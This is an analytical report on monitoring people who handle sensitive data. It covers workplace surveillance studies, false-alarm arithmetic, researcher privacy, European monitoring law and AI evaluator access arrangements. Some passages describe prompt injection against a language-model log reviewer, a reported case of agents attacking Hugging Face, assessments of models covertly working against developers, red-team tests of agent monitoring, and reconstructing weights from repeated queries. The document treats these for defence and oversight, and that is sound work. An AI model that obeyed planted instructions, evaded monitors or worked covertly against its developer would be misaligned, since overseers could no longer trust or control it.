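*Cleaning House* provides some further evidence from 392 restaurants whose owners installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because employees changed their behaviour rather than because the restaurants replaced them. The owners chose when to install the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the researchers measured theft itself instead of asking about intentions.

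### When monitoring fails or backfires

Other research has found that monitoring can make people behave worse. Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022) describes a survey and an experiment by Chase Thiel, a business professor at the University of Wyoming, and his colleagues. The survey of about 100 employees linked monitoring to more rule-breaking, but it cannot show which caused the other, because an employer may start monitoring when its employees already break the rules.

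The experiment avoids this problem. The researchers gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those who expected surveillance were more likely to cheat, according to Mellor (2022) in *Fortune*. With 100 people in each group, a difference in cheating rates could be off by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment is better evidence that monitoring can backfire than of how often it does.

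Thiel and his colleagues think monitored people feel less responsible for their actions and so become more willing to act against their own standards. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly, according to the researchers' account, republished by EQ Consultants.

Some studies have found that monitoring has little effect on misconduct in either direction. A field study by Bhave, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?*, found that more frequent monitoring did not reduce web surfing or personal calls, although employees helped their colleagues more.

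In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that employees had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ravid and colleagues looked at attitudes and performance, and being recorded can discourage someone from opening a patient's file without improving either. The hospital's email was also about one specific act that the employee knew was wrong. Monitoring everything employees do gives them more reason to feel distrusted and less idea of what the employer is looking for.

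The call-centre results, where less checking led to more cheating, directly conflict with those of Thiel's experiment, where people who expected surveillance cheated more. The call-centre employees were used to checks and lost pay when a check found a false pledge. The people in Thiel's experiment did a short series of tasks, were new to the surveillance, and probably had less to lose. Fairness may also help explain the difference, since it mattered in both studies.

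The hospital, call-centre and restaurant studies deserve more weight on misuse because they measured real misconduct by people doing their ordinary jobs. In the hospital and the call centres, the effect came from telling people what a check had found. This is good evidence for reading logs and promptly contacting people about them, but much weaker evidence for silently recording every session, which increases surveillance without giving researchers any sign that someone is checking.

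### Automated detection and false alarms

The hospital could respond the same night because software could apply a simple rule, comparing the employees who had opened a record with those treating the patient. A TRE usually has no equivalent rule, because an approved researcher may open every record in the dataset.

Software can still look for particular methods of misuse. *Redefining Genomic Privacy* proposes that researchers analyse genetic data on a trusted intermediary's computers, which would log everything the researchers do. The logging is meant mainly to deter misuse and is not expected to catch all of it. But the paper suggests that software could one day flag clear anomalies, such as a study of heart drugs that analyses certain repeated sequences on the Y chromosome. Such a study would have little reason to examine these sequences, which people can use to infer a man's surname.

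A rule like this catches only methods that somebody has thought of in advance. Anomaly detection is broader because the software learns what ordinary sessions look like and flags those that differ. It might flag a researcher who normally calculates averages for thousands of patients but has begun to open single records. It would also flag a researcher who had just started a new kind of analysis.

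As with the egress alerts at All of Us, false alarms are a problem because misuse is rare. Suppose that 2 sessions in 10,000 involve misuse, and that the software detects 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions:

- Real alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 1 alert in 57 is real, although the software is right about 99 per cent of sessions. Improving the detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly help, since it would add only 0.2 of a real alert. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes much more difference:

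| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 64% |

Even the worst of these systems would help staff decide which sessions to review. They would have to check about 102 sessions instead of 10,000, and any given case of misuse would have a 90 per cent chance of being among them, compared with about 1 per cent if staff picked 102 sessions at random. Treating an alert as evidence of guilt would be dangerous, because an operator that suspended every flagged researcher would suspend about 55 innocent people for each guilty one.

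A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it also detected 90 per cent of misuse and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless sessions, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the two checks together would leave about 1.6 real alerts and one false alarm. In practice their mistakes would probably be related, because two programs that read the same log are likely to flag the same unusual but harmless sessions.

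### Language models as log readers

A language model could act as the second check by comparing the researcher's scripts and queries with the approved project description to see whether they match. A program that only counts rows cannot do this. For example, a search for four women over 90 in one district might be unusual in a study of childhood asthma but reasonable in a study of very old patients. The model could also give a one- or two-sentence reason for each flag, so that staff could check it quickly.

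The model could assess only what the log recorded, and a text log can miss a filter applied through a menu. A dishonest researcher could also put a misleading comment in a script, or an instruction telling the model to treat the session as harmless. The operator would therefore have to make sure the model treated everything in the log as evidence and did not follow instructions in it.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model as to any other detector, so an operator would need to measure both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate on the operator's own logs. Ordinary sessions are nearly all harmless, so they would give a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Real misuse is too rare to measure the detection rate, so staff would have to act it out in realistic sessions and mix these with the ordinary ones. If the model caught 18 of 20 staged sessions, its true detection rate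 could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Staff might also fail to think of methods that a clever researcher would try.

The response to an alert matters as much as the software. Jiang and colleagues report that the centre later confirmed that all the accesses in the hospital trial were real violations, so a firm warning was appropriate. A TRE whose alerts are mostly false would send most of its warnings to innocent people. If Thiel is right about fairness, this could make some of them behave worse. A neutral question about the purpose of a query would be safer, and would still let the researcher know that someone had noticed it.

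### What applies to vetted researchers

Like the hospital's employees, approved researchers are professionals with a legitimate reason to use the system. The operator knows who they are, and they could lose their access or their job. The hospital trial is therefore a reasonable guide to how researchers might respond to a message sent soon after they do something they should not.

It is a poorer guide to how often the operator could send one. A hospital employee can type in a relative's name, but TREs generally remove names, so a researcher has to work out which record is the relative's. This effort probably discourages casual curiosity, but the misuse can also look much like ordinary filtering and so be harder for software to detect.

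The call-centre experiment suggests a simple way to make log review more visible. An operator that reviewed a 2 per cent sample of sessions could send the researcher a short email after each review, even if it found nothing wrong. Each researcher would get about five emails a year reminding them that somebody reads the logs. The operator should also explain what it is looking for, given what Ravid and colleagues found about purpose and transparency. Operators could test this fairly easily by sending the emails to half their researchers and counting small breaches common enough to measure, such as improper export requests.

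### What applies to a determined thief

The studies of employees provide little evidence about people who have already decided to steal. Criminologists have come closer to testing how such people respond to monitoring. They let hackers break into decoy computers at US universities, then showed some of them a banner warning that the system was monitoring and recording everything they did. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to which crime-prevention programmes work, reviewed three randomised trials of such banners and rated the banners "Ineffective".

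In the largest trial, hackers broke into 660 computers a total of 2,942 times. Those who saw the banner came back just as often as those who did not. In a smaller trial, the banner shortened visits but did not make hackers more likely to leave at once. In a third trial, it did not stop them from exploring the computer or changing its file permissions. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, this was also true of hackers who had logged in with an administrator's password.

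The team that ran the largest trial gave a more favourable account of it in START's *A Surveillance Banner on Compromised Computer Systems Reduces Hackers’ Active Engagement* (2015). A hacker has to type commands to do any damage. Among hackers who stayed for at least 50 seconds, those who saw the banner were 8 per cent less likely to type any. The effect on second visits depended on what the hacker had done the first time:

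| Hacker's first visit | Typed commands on second visit, with banner | Typed commands on second visit, without banner |
|---|---|---|
| Typed no commands | 38% | 47% |
| Typed commands | 67% | 63% |

The banner may therefore have deterred some hesitant hackers, but it did not deter those who had already started. START calls this modest support for deterrence. The comparison is also less reliable than the main result, because the banner could have influenced which hackers typed commands on their first visit.

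These hackers were anonymous and had little reason to fear punishment. Some may have been automated programs that could not read a warning. An approved researcher whose name is on every log entry has much more to lose. But a thief may use someone else's account, as in two of the UK Biobank cases, and Google's logging did not deter Linwei Ding, who used his own account.

The hospital's method would also come too late to stop this kind of theft. All 444 employees had already opened a patient's record before the hospital could warn anyone, so its emails prevented only repeat offences. Preventing those was still worthwhile, because each further look would have intruded on the patient again. But a thief who copies a whole dataset or a model's weights needs to succeed only once, so even a warning sent the same night would arrive after the loss.

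## Researchers' privacy objections and the replies

A trusted research environment (TRE) that records every session mostly collects information about honest researchers. Lehväslaiho and colleagues make the most detailed published objection to this in an annex to their specification for European health data. Several of them work for organisations that build or run TREs, including CSC, a Finnish computing centre. They know what logging involves in practice, but their employers might also have to pay for it.

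### The objection from people who build TREs

Lehväslaiho and colleagues read EU law as obliging operators to record every action a user takes inside the environment, including actions that have nothing to do with sensitive data. They call this a severe violation of users' privacy and know of very few services that do it. The interviews by Kavianpour and colleagues also suggest that full logging is rare, since only two of the 19 TREs were said to keep a full log from log-on to log-off. But this is weak evidence that full logging is wrong, since a practice can be rare because it is expensive or because nobody has asked for it.

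The objection also relies on the widest possible reading of the law. Article 73 requires logs of "activities", which an operator could reasonably take to mean what researchers do with health data, excluding their chats and notes. The objection is strong against recording everything but much weaker against logging queries and opened files, and the specification itself recommends something close to this narrower log elsewhere. An operator under Article 73 could therefore cite the objection as a reason to limit an activity log, but not as a reason to have none.

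The annex also points out that the authorities have already vetted these researchers and approved their access, which its authors believe makes the researchers the data controllers, the people legally responsible for how personal data are used. Vetting reduces the risk, but the UK Biobank data offered for sale left through the accounts of approved researchers. The point about controllers arguably favours logging, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow the rules, and the specification cites this duty as a reason to keep reliable logs. The specification also describes the party responsible for the data as an entity, with individual researchers as its authorised users. A university in that position has good reason to want a record of what its researchers did.

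Lehväslaiho and colleagues add that the GDPR was written to prevent this kind of collection of "unspecified personal data". The GDPR requires a stated purpose and limits collection to the data needed for it. An operator that records everything in case it proves useful would struggle to meet either condition. But an operator that logs database queries to check them against a permit has a clear purpose, and Article 73 requires it to keep logs of some kind.

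The last complaint is that activity logs are too large to analyse and miss much of what graphical programs do. Operators can reduce the volume by logging only the folders and databases that hold health data. Activity in graphical programs is harder to capture. Screen video would record some of what the logs miss, so an operator could respond to this complaint by recording more rather than less.

### Checking exports instead

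The paper favours putting the effort into making sure that exported results are anonymous. It also calls for operators to keep a copy of every export for a long time, in case doubts arise later. These measures intrude much less on researchers, because they cover only what researchers choose to export. Checking exports would also have helped UK Biobank, where nobody checked whether exported results contained individual records.

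An export archive would miss anything a researcher only looked up on screen. Lehväslaiho and colleagues acknowledge that checking exports properly is also difficult. Researchers export intermediate results as well as final ones, sometimes frequently and in large volumes, and staff would need expertise in every field of health research to judge them all. They therefore suggest training researchers, giving them automatic feedback and storing the exports "as if they were logs", for closer review if a concern arises. Many exports would then go unread, much like the activity logs they are supposed to replace. European operators also cannot choose between reviewing exports and logging activity, since Article 73 requires both a review of downloads and a log of activities.

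A public consultation on the draft specification drew 80 responses from 13 countries, about 41 per cent of them from public organisations and 29 per cent from academic ones. Some respondents considered exhaustive logging infeasible or too costly, and some worried about privacy. The published summary does not report how many held each view or whether any of them were researchers who use trusted research environments.

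The specification's lead author, Heikki Lehväslaiho, was more conciliatory at a workshop in autumn 2025. *Schriftliche Zusammenfassung der Q&As zur Online-Workshopreihe EHDS* (2025), a written summary of the answers given there, published by the German research association TMF, reports his view that researchers need a great deal of freedom in how they work. In return, he wanted a sufficiently automated system to hold them accountable in whatever way the authorities consider necessary. He did not discuss activity logs directly, but such a system would presumably need some record of what researchers do.

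### The privacy of the people in the data

Patients have a claim to privacy too, and they have less choice than researchers. A researcher applies for access, agrees to the terms and can stop at any time. Under the European health data rules, researchers can use patients' records without consent, although patients can opt out. According to TMF, a patient who opts out while a project is running stays in that project's data. The patient cannot see how researchers use the record, but an activity log lets someone else check on the patient's behalf.

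Researchers also have less reason to expect privacy in a TRE than on an ordinary work computer. They enter it for one approved purpose, and it usually has no internet access, so a recording is unlikely to show personal email or shopping.

This could change if researchers use TREs for conversation as well as analysis. Lehväslaiho and colleagues want project members to hold their chats, phone calls and video calls inside the environment where possible, so that they do not reveal sensitive details elsewhere. They also suggest a shared project logbook and a private space for each researcher. Moving conversations inside would protect patients, but a screen recording would then capture colleagues joking, complaining or discussing each other's work. The case for leaving these tools out of the recording grows stronger as a TRE offers more of them.

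Logs can also remove most of the suspicion from an innocent researcher, even if they are incomplete. Suppose a file leaks from a project with six members, all equally likely to have taken it, and only the culprit ever opened it. If the log captures 80 per cent of file openings, the culprit has a 20 per cent chance of leaving no entry. For a member with no entry, the probability of guilt falls from 1/6, or about 17 per cent, to (1/6 × 0.2) ÷ (1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6), or about 4 per cent. But the log would point to the wrong person if the culprit had borrowed an account, as happened at UK Biobank.

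### What researchers themselves have said

There are few published complaints by researchers about having their sessions recorded. The notes of the 2023 workshop mention strong resistance to monitoring users, but not who was resisting.

*Home and remote access* (Ritchie, 2024) lists concerns that researchers raised with a team reviewing UK data services, none of which was about monitoring. Researchers said that universities were slow to sign the agreements that remote work requires, that they had to use university laptops, and that applying for permission to work from home took time and added uncertainty. They even wanted easier access to SafePods, which are small secure rooms with security cameras and biometric locks.

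This suggests many researchers will accept being monitored to get access to data. But the review did not formally interview researchers, so it may have missed people who disliked being monitored. Many researchers may also not know what their TRE records about them, since operators publish so little about it.

Researchers who study social media have objected to a similar environment. Meta and some other companies now let researchers analyse platform data only in "clean rooms", which the companies or their partners host. Bruns and Vodden, two Australian researchers who work with such data, argue that this tight control implies that researchers cannot be trusted. Their other complaints are mostly practical, such as the limited choice of tools. One of Meta's environments deletes researchers' working data on the first of every month, which makes long-term studies very difficult. Bruns and Vodden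 do not mention monitoring either, although a company that logged activity in its clean room could learn what its critics were investigating.

### Ideas, working habits and academic freedom

Researchers could reasonably raise several objections to recording. Few have done so in print, but that does not show that recording is harmless.

The first objection is that a recording reveals unpublished ideas. It shows which questions a researcher asked, which approaches failed and which result looked promising, perhaps months before publication. Staff at a university trusted research environment may work in the same field or know people who do. An operator can reply that its staff have a duty of confidentiality and already see unpublished results when they check exports. But a recording also contains abandoned attempts that the researcher never chose to export, so fewer people should be able to open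 recordings than exports.

Recordings could also help an employer judge performance, because they show how long researchers worked, how often they paused and how many mistakes they made. They would be particularly revealing about people who work from home. According to Ritchie, home access helps disabled researchers and those with limited time, and researchers value being able to work in short bursts and outside office hours. The times in a log could therefore suggest that someone is ill or has caring duties. The operator can largely meet this objection by promising to use recordings only for data protection and to give them to a researcher's employer only in a misuse case. The promise needs to be in the terms of use, because an employer may ask for the recordings.

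Recording researchers who work from home is usually less intrusive than it sounds, because software on the operator's server captures the remote desktop but not the researcher's room, family or personal computer. A webcam would capture the room and be far harder to justify, and it still would not address all of operators' concerns about home working. Ritchie found that TREs were reluctant to ban researchers from sharing their screens with each other, partly because they could not monitor or control such sharing.

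A researcher who expects to explain every odd query may also explore less. Open-ended research depends on following up strange results, which can look suspicious in a log. For example, a researcher might open three patients' records because their blood pressure readings seem impossible. Operators want to discourage people from looking up individuals, but recording could also discourage this kind of checking. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in a TRE, and the studies of monitored workers looked at misconduct and performance rather than curiosity. An operator could reduce the risk by saying in advance that checking odd records is acceptable.

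Academic freedom is most at risk when the operator has an interest in the findings. If a researcher used a government TRE to study whether a health policy had caused deaths, officials who could read the logs might learn of the result early and prepare to discredit it. The reply that researchers agreed to monitoring is weak here, because they may have no other way to get the data. A better safeguard is to have people outside the department under study control the logs.

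### The law on monitoring people at work

Courts and regulators have dealt with similar complaints from employees. The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, who worked in sales, had set up a messaging account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. It monitored the account for several days, showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and then dismissed him.

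The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect his private life. He knew about the ban on personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go, or that it might read his messages. The judgment lists what national courts should consider in such cases:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring before it began
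- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger for reading content than for logging that a message was sent
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards there were.

Employers can sometimes monitor staff lawfully without telling them. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted hidden cameras at a supermarket's checkouts because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and the cameras covered a limited area for ten days.

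The UK Information Commissioner's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers applies data protection law in much the same way. Employers should have a clear purpose, use the least intrusive means, and tell workers what they monitor and why. They must assess the risks in writing before starting any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. The guidance also warns that people have a greater expectation of privacy at home.

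In 2013 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, reported that it had ordered a company to stop using a keylogger on its employees' computers. It accepted that a strong security need, such as preventing the disclosure of trade secrets, could justify a keylogger if the employer specifically notified staff. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as possible idleness and took regular screenshots of some employees' computers. The screenshots could capture private messages and passwords.

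Most TRE researchers work for a university rather than the operator, so these cases do not apply exactly. But European and British data protection law covers any organisation that logs what a named person does, and the human rights convention binds public operators such as health services and statistical offices. A court would probably ask similar questions about a TRE.

### A recorded session under these tests

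Notice is the easiest test to pass, although some operators might fail it at present. Telling researchers only that a service is "continuously monitored", as the ONS does, omits the kind of detail that mattered in Bărbulescu's case. An operator could fix this with a paragraph stating what it records, for how long, who may see it and why. Having researchers click "accept" would help prove that they were notified, but it probably would not be valid consent, because they cannot reach the data if they refuse.

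Whether recording is necessary depends on what the operator is trying to detect and which tools researchers use. Protecting thousands of patients' records is a far stronger reason to record than measuring idleness, so the CNIL's fine is a poor precedent against TREs. Continuous video would still be hard to justify as necessary where researchers work only through scripts or database queries, but it would be easier to justify where they use menus.

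Whether recording is proportionate depends on what it captures and who can view it. A recording of one dataset's window that only two people can open is much less intrusive than a recording of the whole desktop and keystrokes that the entire support team can browse. Keystroke logging is particularly hard to justify because it can capture passwords and sentences the researcher deleted before anyone else saw them.

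A court would also ask about less intrusive methods, and TREs have several, including query logs, output checking and systems that run code on researchers' behalf. An operator that already uses these would have to explain what video adds. A possible future need would be a weak justification if staff have never used a recording to resolve an incident.

Temporarily recording a researcher whom staff have good reason to suspect would be easiest to defend, as in the supermarket case. A focused text log of everyone's access to data should also be defensible if the operator gives proper notice. Permanent video and keystroke recording of every researcher would be hardest to defend, particularly if nobody reviews the recordings. These predictions are based on cases about employers, and a court might give more weight to the sensitivity of health data.

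### Ways to record less and limit who sees it

An operator can replace names in the logs with aliases, so that reviewers judge a query without knowing who ran it. Lehväslaiho and colleagues allow aliases if each belongs to one person and the operator can always identify that person, which would satisfy the European requirement for identifiable logs. Someone other than the reviewer should hold the list that matches aliases to names. Aliases offer little protection in a small project, because a reviewer who sees the project's title may know its only member.

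Operators can also lock recordings so that nobody can open one alone. For example, the head of security and a data protection officer could each hold half of the key and release a recording only for a written reason. Using separate encryption keys can limit the damage if someone still gains access. The password manager Dashlane encrypts each customer team's activity logs with a different key to protect them from outside attackers and insiders. A TRE could do the same for each project, so that one stolen key would not open every recording.

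A two-person lock makes routine review of video impractical, and the hospital trial suggests that reviewing logs and quickly contacting people is what changes behaviour. An operator could avoid much of this conflict by having staff and software regularly review text logs of data access that identify researchers only by alias, and by keeping video locked unless a log or a complaint gives a reason to open it.

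Recording only a random sample of sessions protects the privacy of more people, but the operator cannot count on having video of a particular incident. If a TRE records 2 per cent of sessions and a researcher misuses data in ten, the chance that at least one of those ten was recorded is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent.

Masking chats and personal notes protects researchers' privacy, but someone could hide patients' details by pasting them into the masked window. An operator could reduce this risk by blocking large pastes into the chat, or by logging how much text a researcher pastes without keeping the text.

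Short retention reduces the amount of footage that anyone could misuse or steal. A TRE that records 4,500 hours a week would hold 58,500 hours if it kept video for 13 weeks and 468,000 if it kept it for two years. But Google needed network records going back 19 months to find Linwei Ding's earlier uploads. An operator could delete video after 13 weeks, except for recordings connected to an open complaint, and keep the less intrusive text logs for several years.

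Researchers should also be able to see recordings of themselves, especially if someone accuses them of misuse. Data protection law generally gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, but a recording of a TRE session may also show patients' records. The operator could blur those records or let the researcher watch the recording inside the TRE.

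## What AI companies now allow outside researchers to do, and what is recorded

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work in their offices. Until then, most evaluators had only queried models remotely. On site, they can also read internal records and talk to staff. They can learn a great deal this way without handling the files that contain the models' weights.

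### Testing a model from outside

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model saved during training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, OpenAI said that outside assessors had used early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It listed the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, among the organisations it had worked with.

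In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described giving the institute deeper access. Its staff could test models with safeguards switched off, and they learned non-public details of how the safeguards worked, which helped them look for ways around them. The staff were still querying running models and did not handle the weights.

When evaluators work remotely, the company's servers process every prompt they send, so the company can log the whole test. It cannot see the notes and analysis on the evaluators' own computers, which the evaluators have to protect themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published some of the methods it uses to protect this material. According to METR (2026), only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its answers, staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and they make a private copy of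 their code for each evaluation.

Attackers also target evaluators' own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them query public models at METR's expense, according to a security update from METR (2026). A key of this kind lets a thief use a model but not copy its weights. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

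Companies have sometimes given remote evaluators much more than a model's answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential details could appear in the public report.

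### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to the systems' safety. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate its models.

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

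Employee-like access does not necessarily include a model's weights. At a company that restricts its weights to a few people, most employees can run a model and study its training without being able to copy it. EconoTimes' account of METR's terms covers neither access to weights nor logging. METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, so Anthropic could presumably log its work as it would an employee's.

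Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a piece of information belongs in one. In an early case, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on 5 November. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

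METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could also disagree with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not see most of the evidence for METR's wider assessment.

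METR had less independence in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can suppress a critical review without readers knowing it existed, so the reviews that do appear are weaker evidence.

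### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Its protocols for these organisations include a secure on-site environment, a process for resolving disputes, and "cool off periods" connected with conflicts of interest.

Depending on the assessment, the organisations can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list that includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. "Access to checkpoints" could mean opening the weight files or only prompting the model. The wording for METR is more specific. Its staff can sample from checkpoints, which means prompting them and collecting the answers.

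| Assessor | What it will assess | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff who can explain them |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models | Training runs and alignment | Models' internal calculations, through Goodfire's own platform |
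| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, records from monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Goodfire's work comes closest to the weights, because software has to run alongside a model to read its internal calculations. That does not mean its staff can copy the weights. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

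Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, using OpenAI's devices. OpenAI must approve each person and can refuse someone over security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

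Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions of confidential information. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it can test at least one of them. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee will receive the complete findings.

The announcement explains who pays for the computing but does not mention weights or logging. It does not state whether OpenAI records the assessors' screens, how long it keeps any logs or who may read them. Because OpenAI provides the devices and infrastructure, it could record nearly everything the assessors do on them.

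Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will publish two reports. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo must get OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything learned in conversation with employees, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

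Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give evaluators. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable. Two months earlier, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for the fuller access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

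### Studying a model's internals through a remote service

Some research requires access to more than a model's answers but doesn't require a copy of its weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US project based at Northeastern University, runs large models on its own computers and lets researchers remotely examine or change the models' internal calculations. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and NDIF exists mainly because few universities can afford the hardware to run them. Its method could also work for a model whose weights are confidential.

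A researcher writes a short program on their own computer with NNsight, a free programming library. The program might give the model a sentence, read the output of its thirtieth layer, set some of those numbers to zero and measure how the predicted next word changes. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF with the researcher's access key. NDIF queues the job, runs it on a copy of the model that many users share, and returns only the values the program specified. The change applies only to that job, so the next user gets the original model.

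Each request specifies the model, the sentence, and every internal value the researcher read or altered. Like OpenSAFELY, an operator that keeps these requests has a precise activity log without recording anyone's screen.

A company using this method for secret weights would also have to limit what the service returns. Many parts of a model multiply a list of numbers by a fixed grid of weights. If the list has 8,000 numbers, about 8,000 suitably varied inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate the whole grid. A user could collect these through requests that each look like ordinary research, unless the operator capped the total amount of data each user could save.

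Companies have also let customers alter confidential models without giving them the weights. In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples of the answers they wanted. Customers could query their private version of the model, but OpenAI kept the altered weights. OpenAI also necessarily received the training examples, which could reveal much about an evaluator's methods.

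### A pilot with secure enclaves

With any of these services, the company can see the evaluator's tests. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's administrator cannot read, can hide them. The hardware first produces a signed statement identifying the software inside, so both sides can check that it is the program they agreed on. The company then sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the test questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

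OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested this method in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a confidential one, and harmless questions in place of secret tests, so it demonstrated the method but did not evaluate a dangerous model.

The signed statement can prove which program ran without revealing the questions or the weights. It works best for a test that both sides can agree on in advance. An evaluator who wants to follow up a strange result with new questions would need a program that allows this, and the company would have to trust that the program could not be used to extract the weights.

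### How companies restrict their own staff

Evaluators who work on site use systems that companies also protect against their own employees. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security measures for its most capable models at the time. One was two-person authorisation, which means that anyone who wants access to the model weights needs a second person's approval. Anthropic also limited which programs could run on employees' computers.

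Another measure is to limit outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, this gives security staff much more time to notice and block a transfer. A 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, about nine days at 10 megabits per second, and about three months at 1 megabit per second. The same limit would give a TRE almost no protection, because a 10-kilobyte patient record takes less than a tenth of a second to copy even at 1 megabit per second.

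Anthropic called its bandwidth controls preliminary and expected to tighten them. It also did not require this level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, who include employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. This exclusion matters if outside evaluators get similar access.

OpenAI published its approach to securing its research systems in June 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. The storage was not open to the internet, and the research systems could send data only to approved destinations.

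Two-person approval produces a useful log of who requested access, who approved it, and when. The log does not show what the requester did after getting in. Approvers may also start approving requests automatically if nearly all of them are legitimate, as happens with staff who hear too many innocent explanations for egress alerts.

Outsiders have tested companies' monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to a summary METR published in March 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had run a similar three-week test at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses. Both tests concerned agents, but they are a reason to have outsiders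 test the logging of human sessions too.

### When the assessed company holds the log

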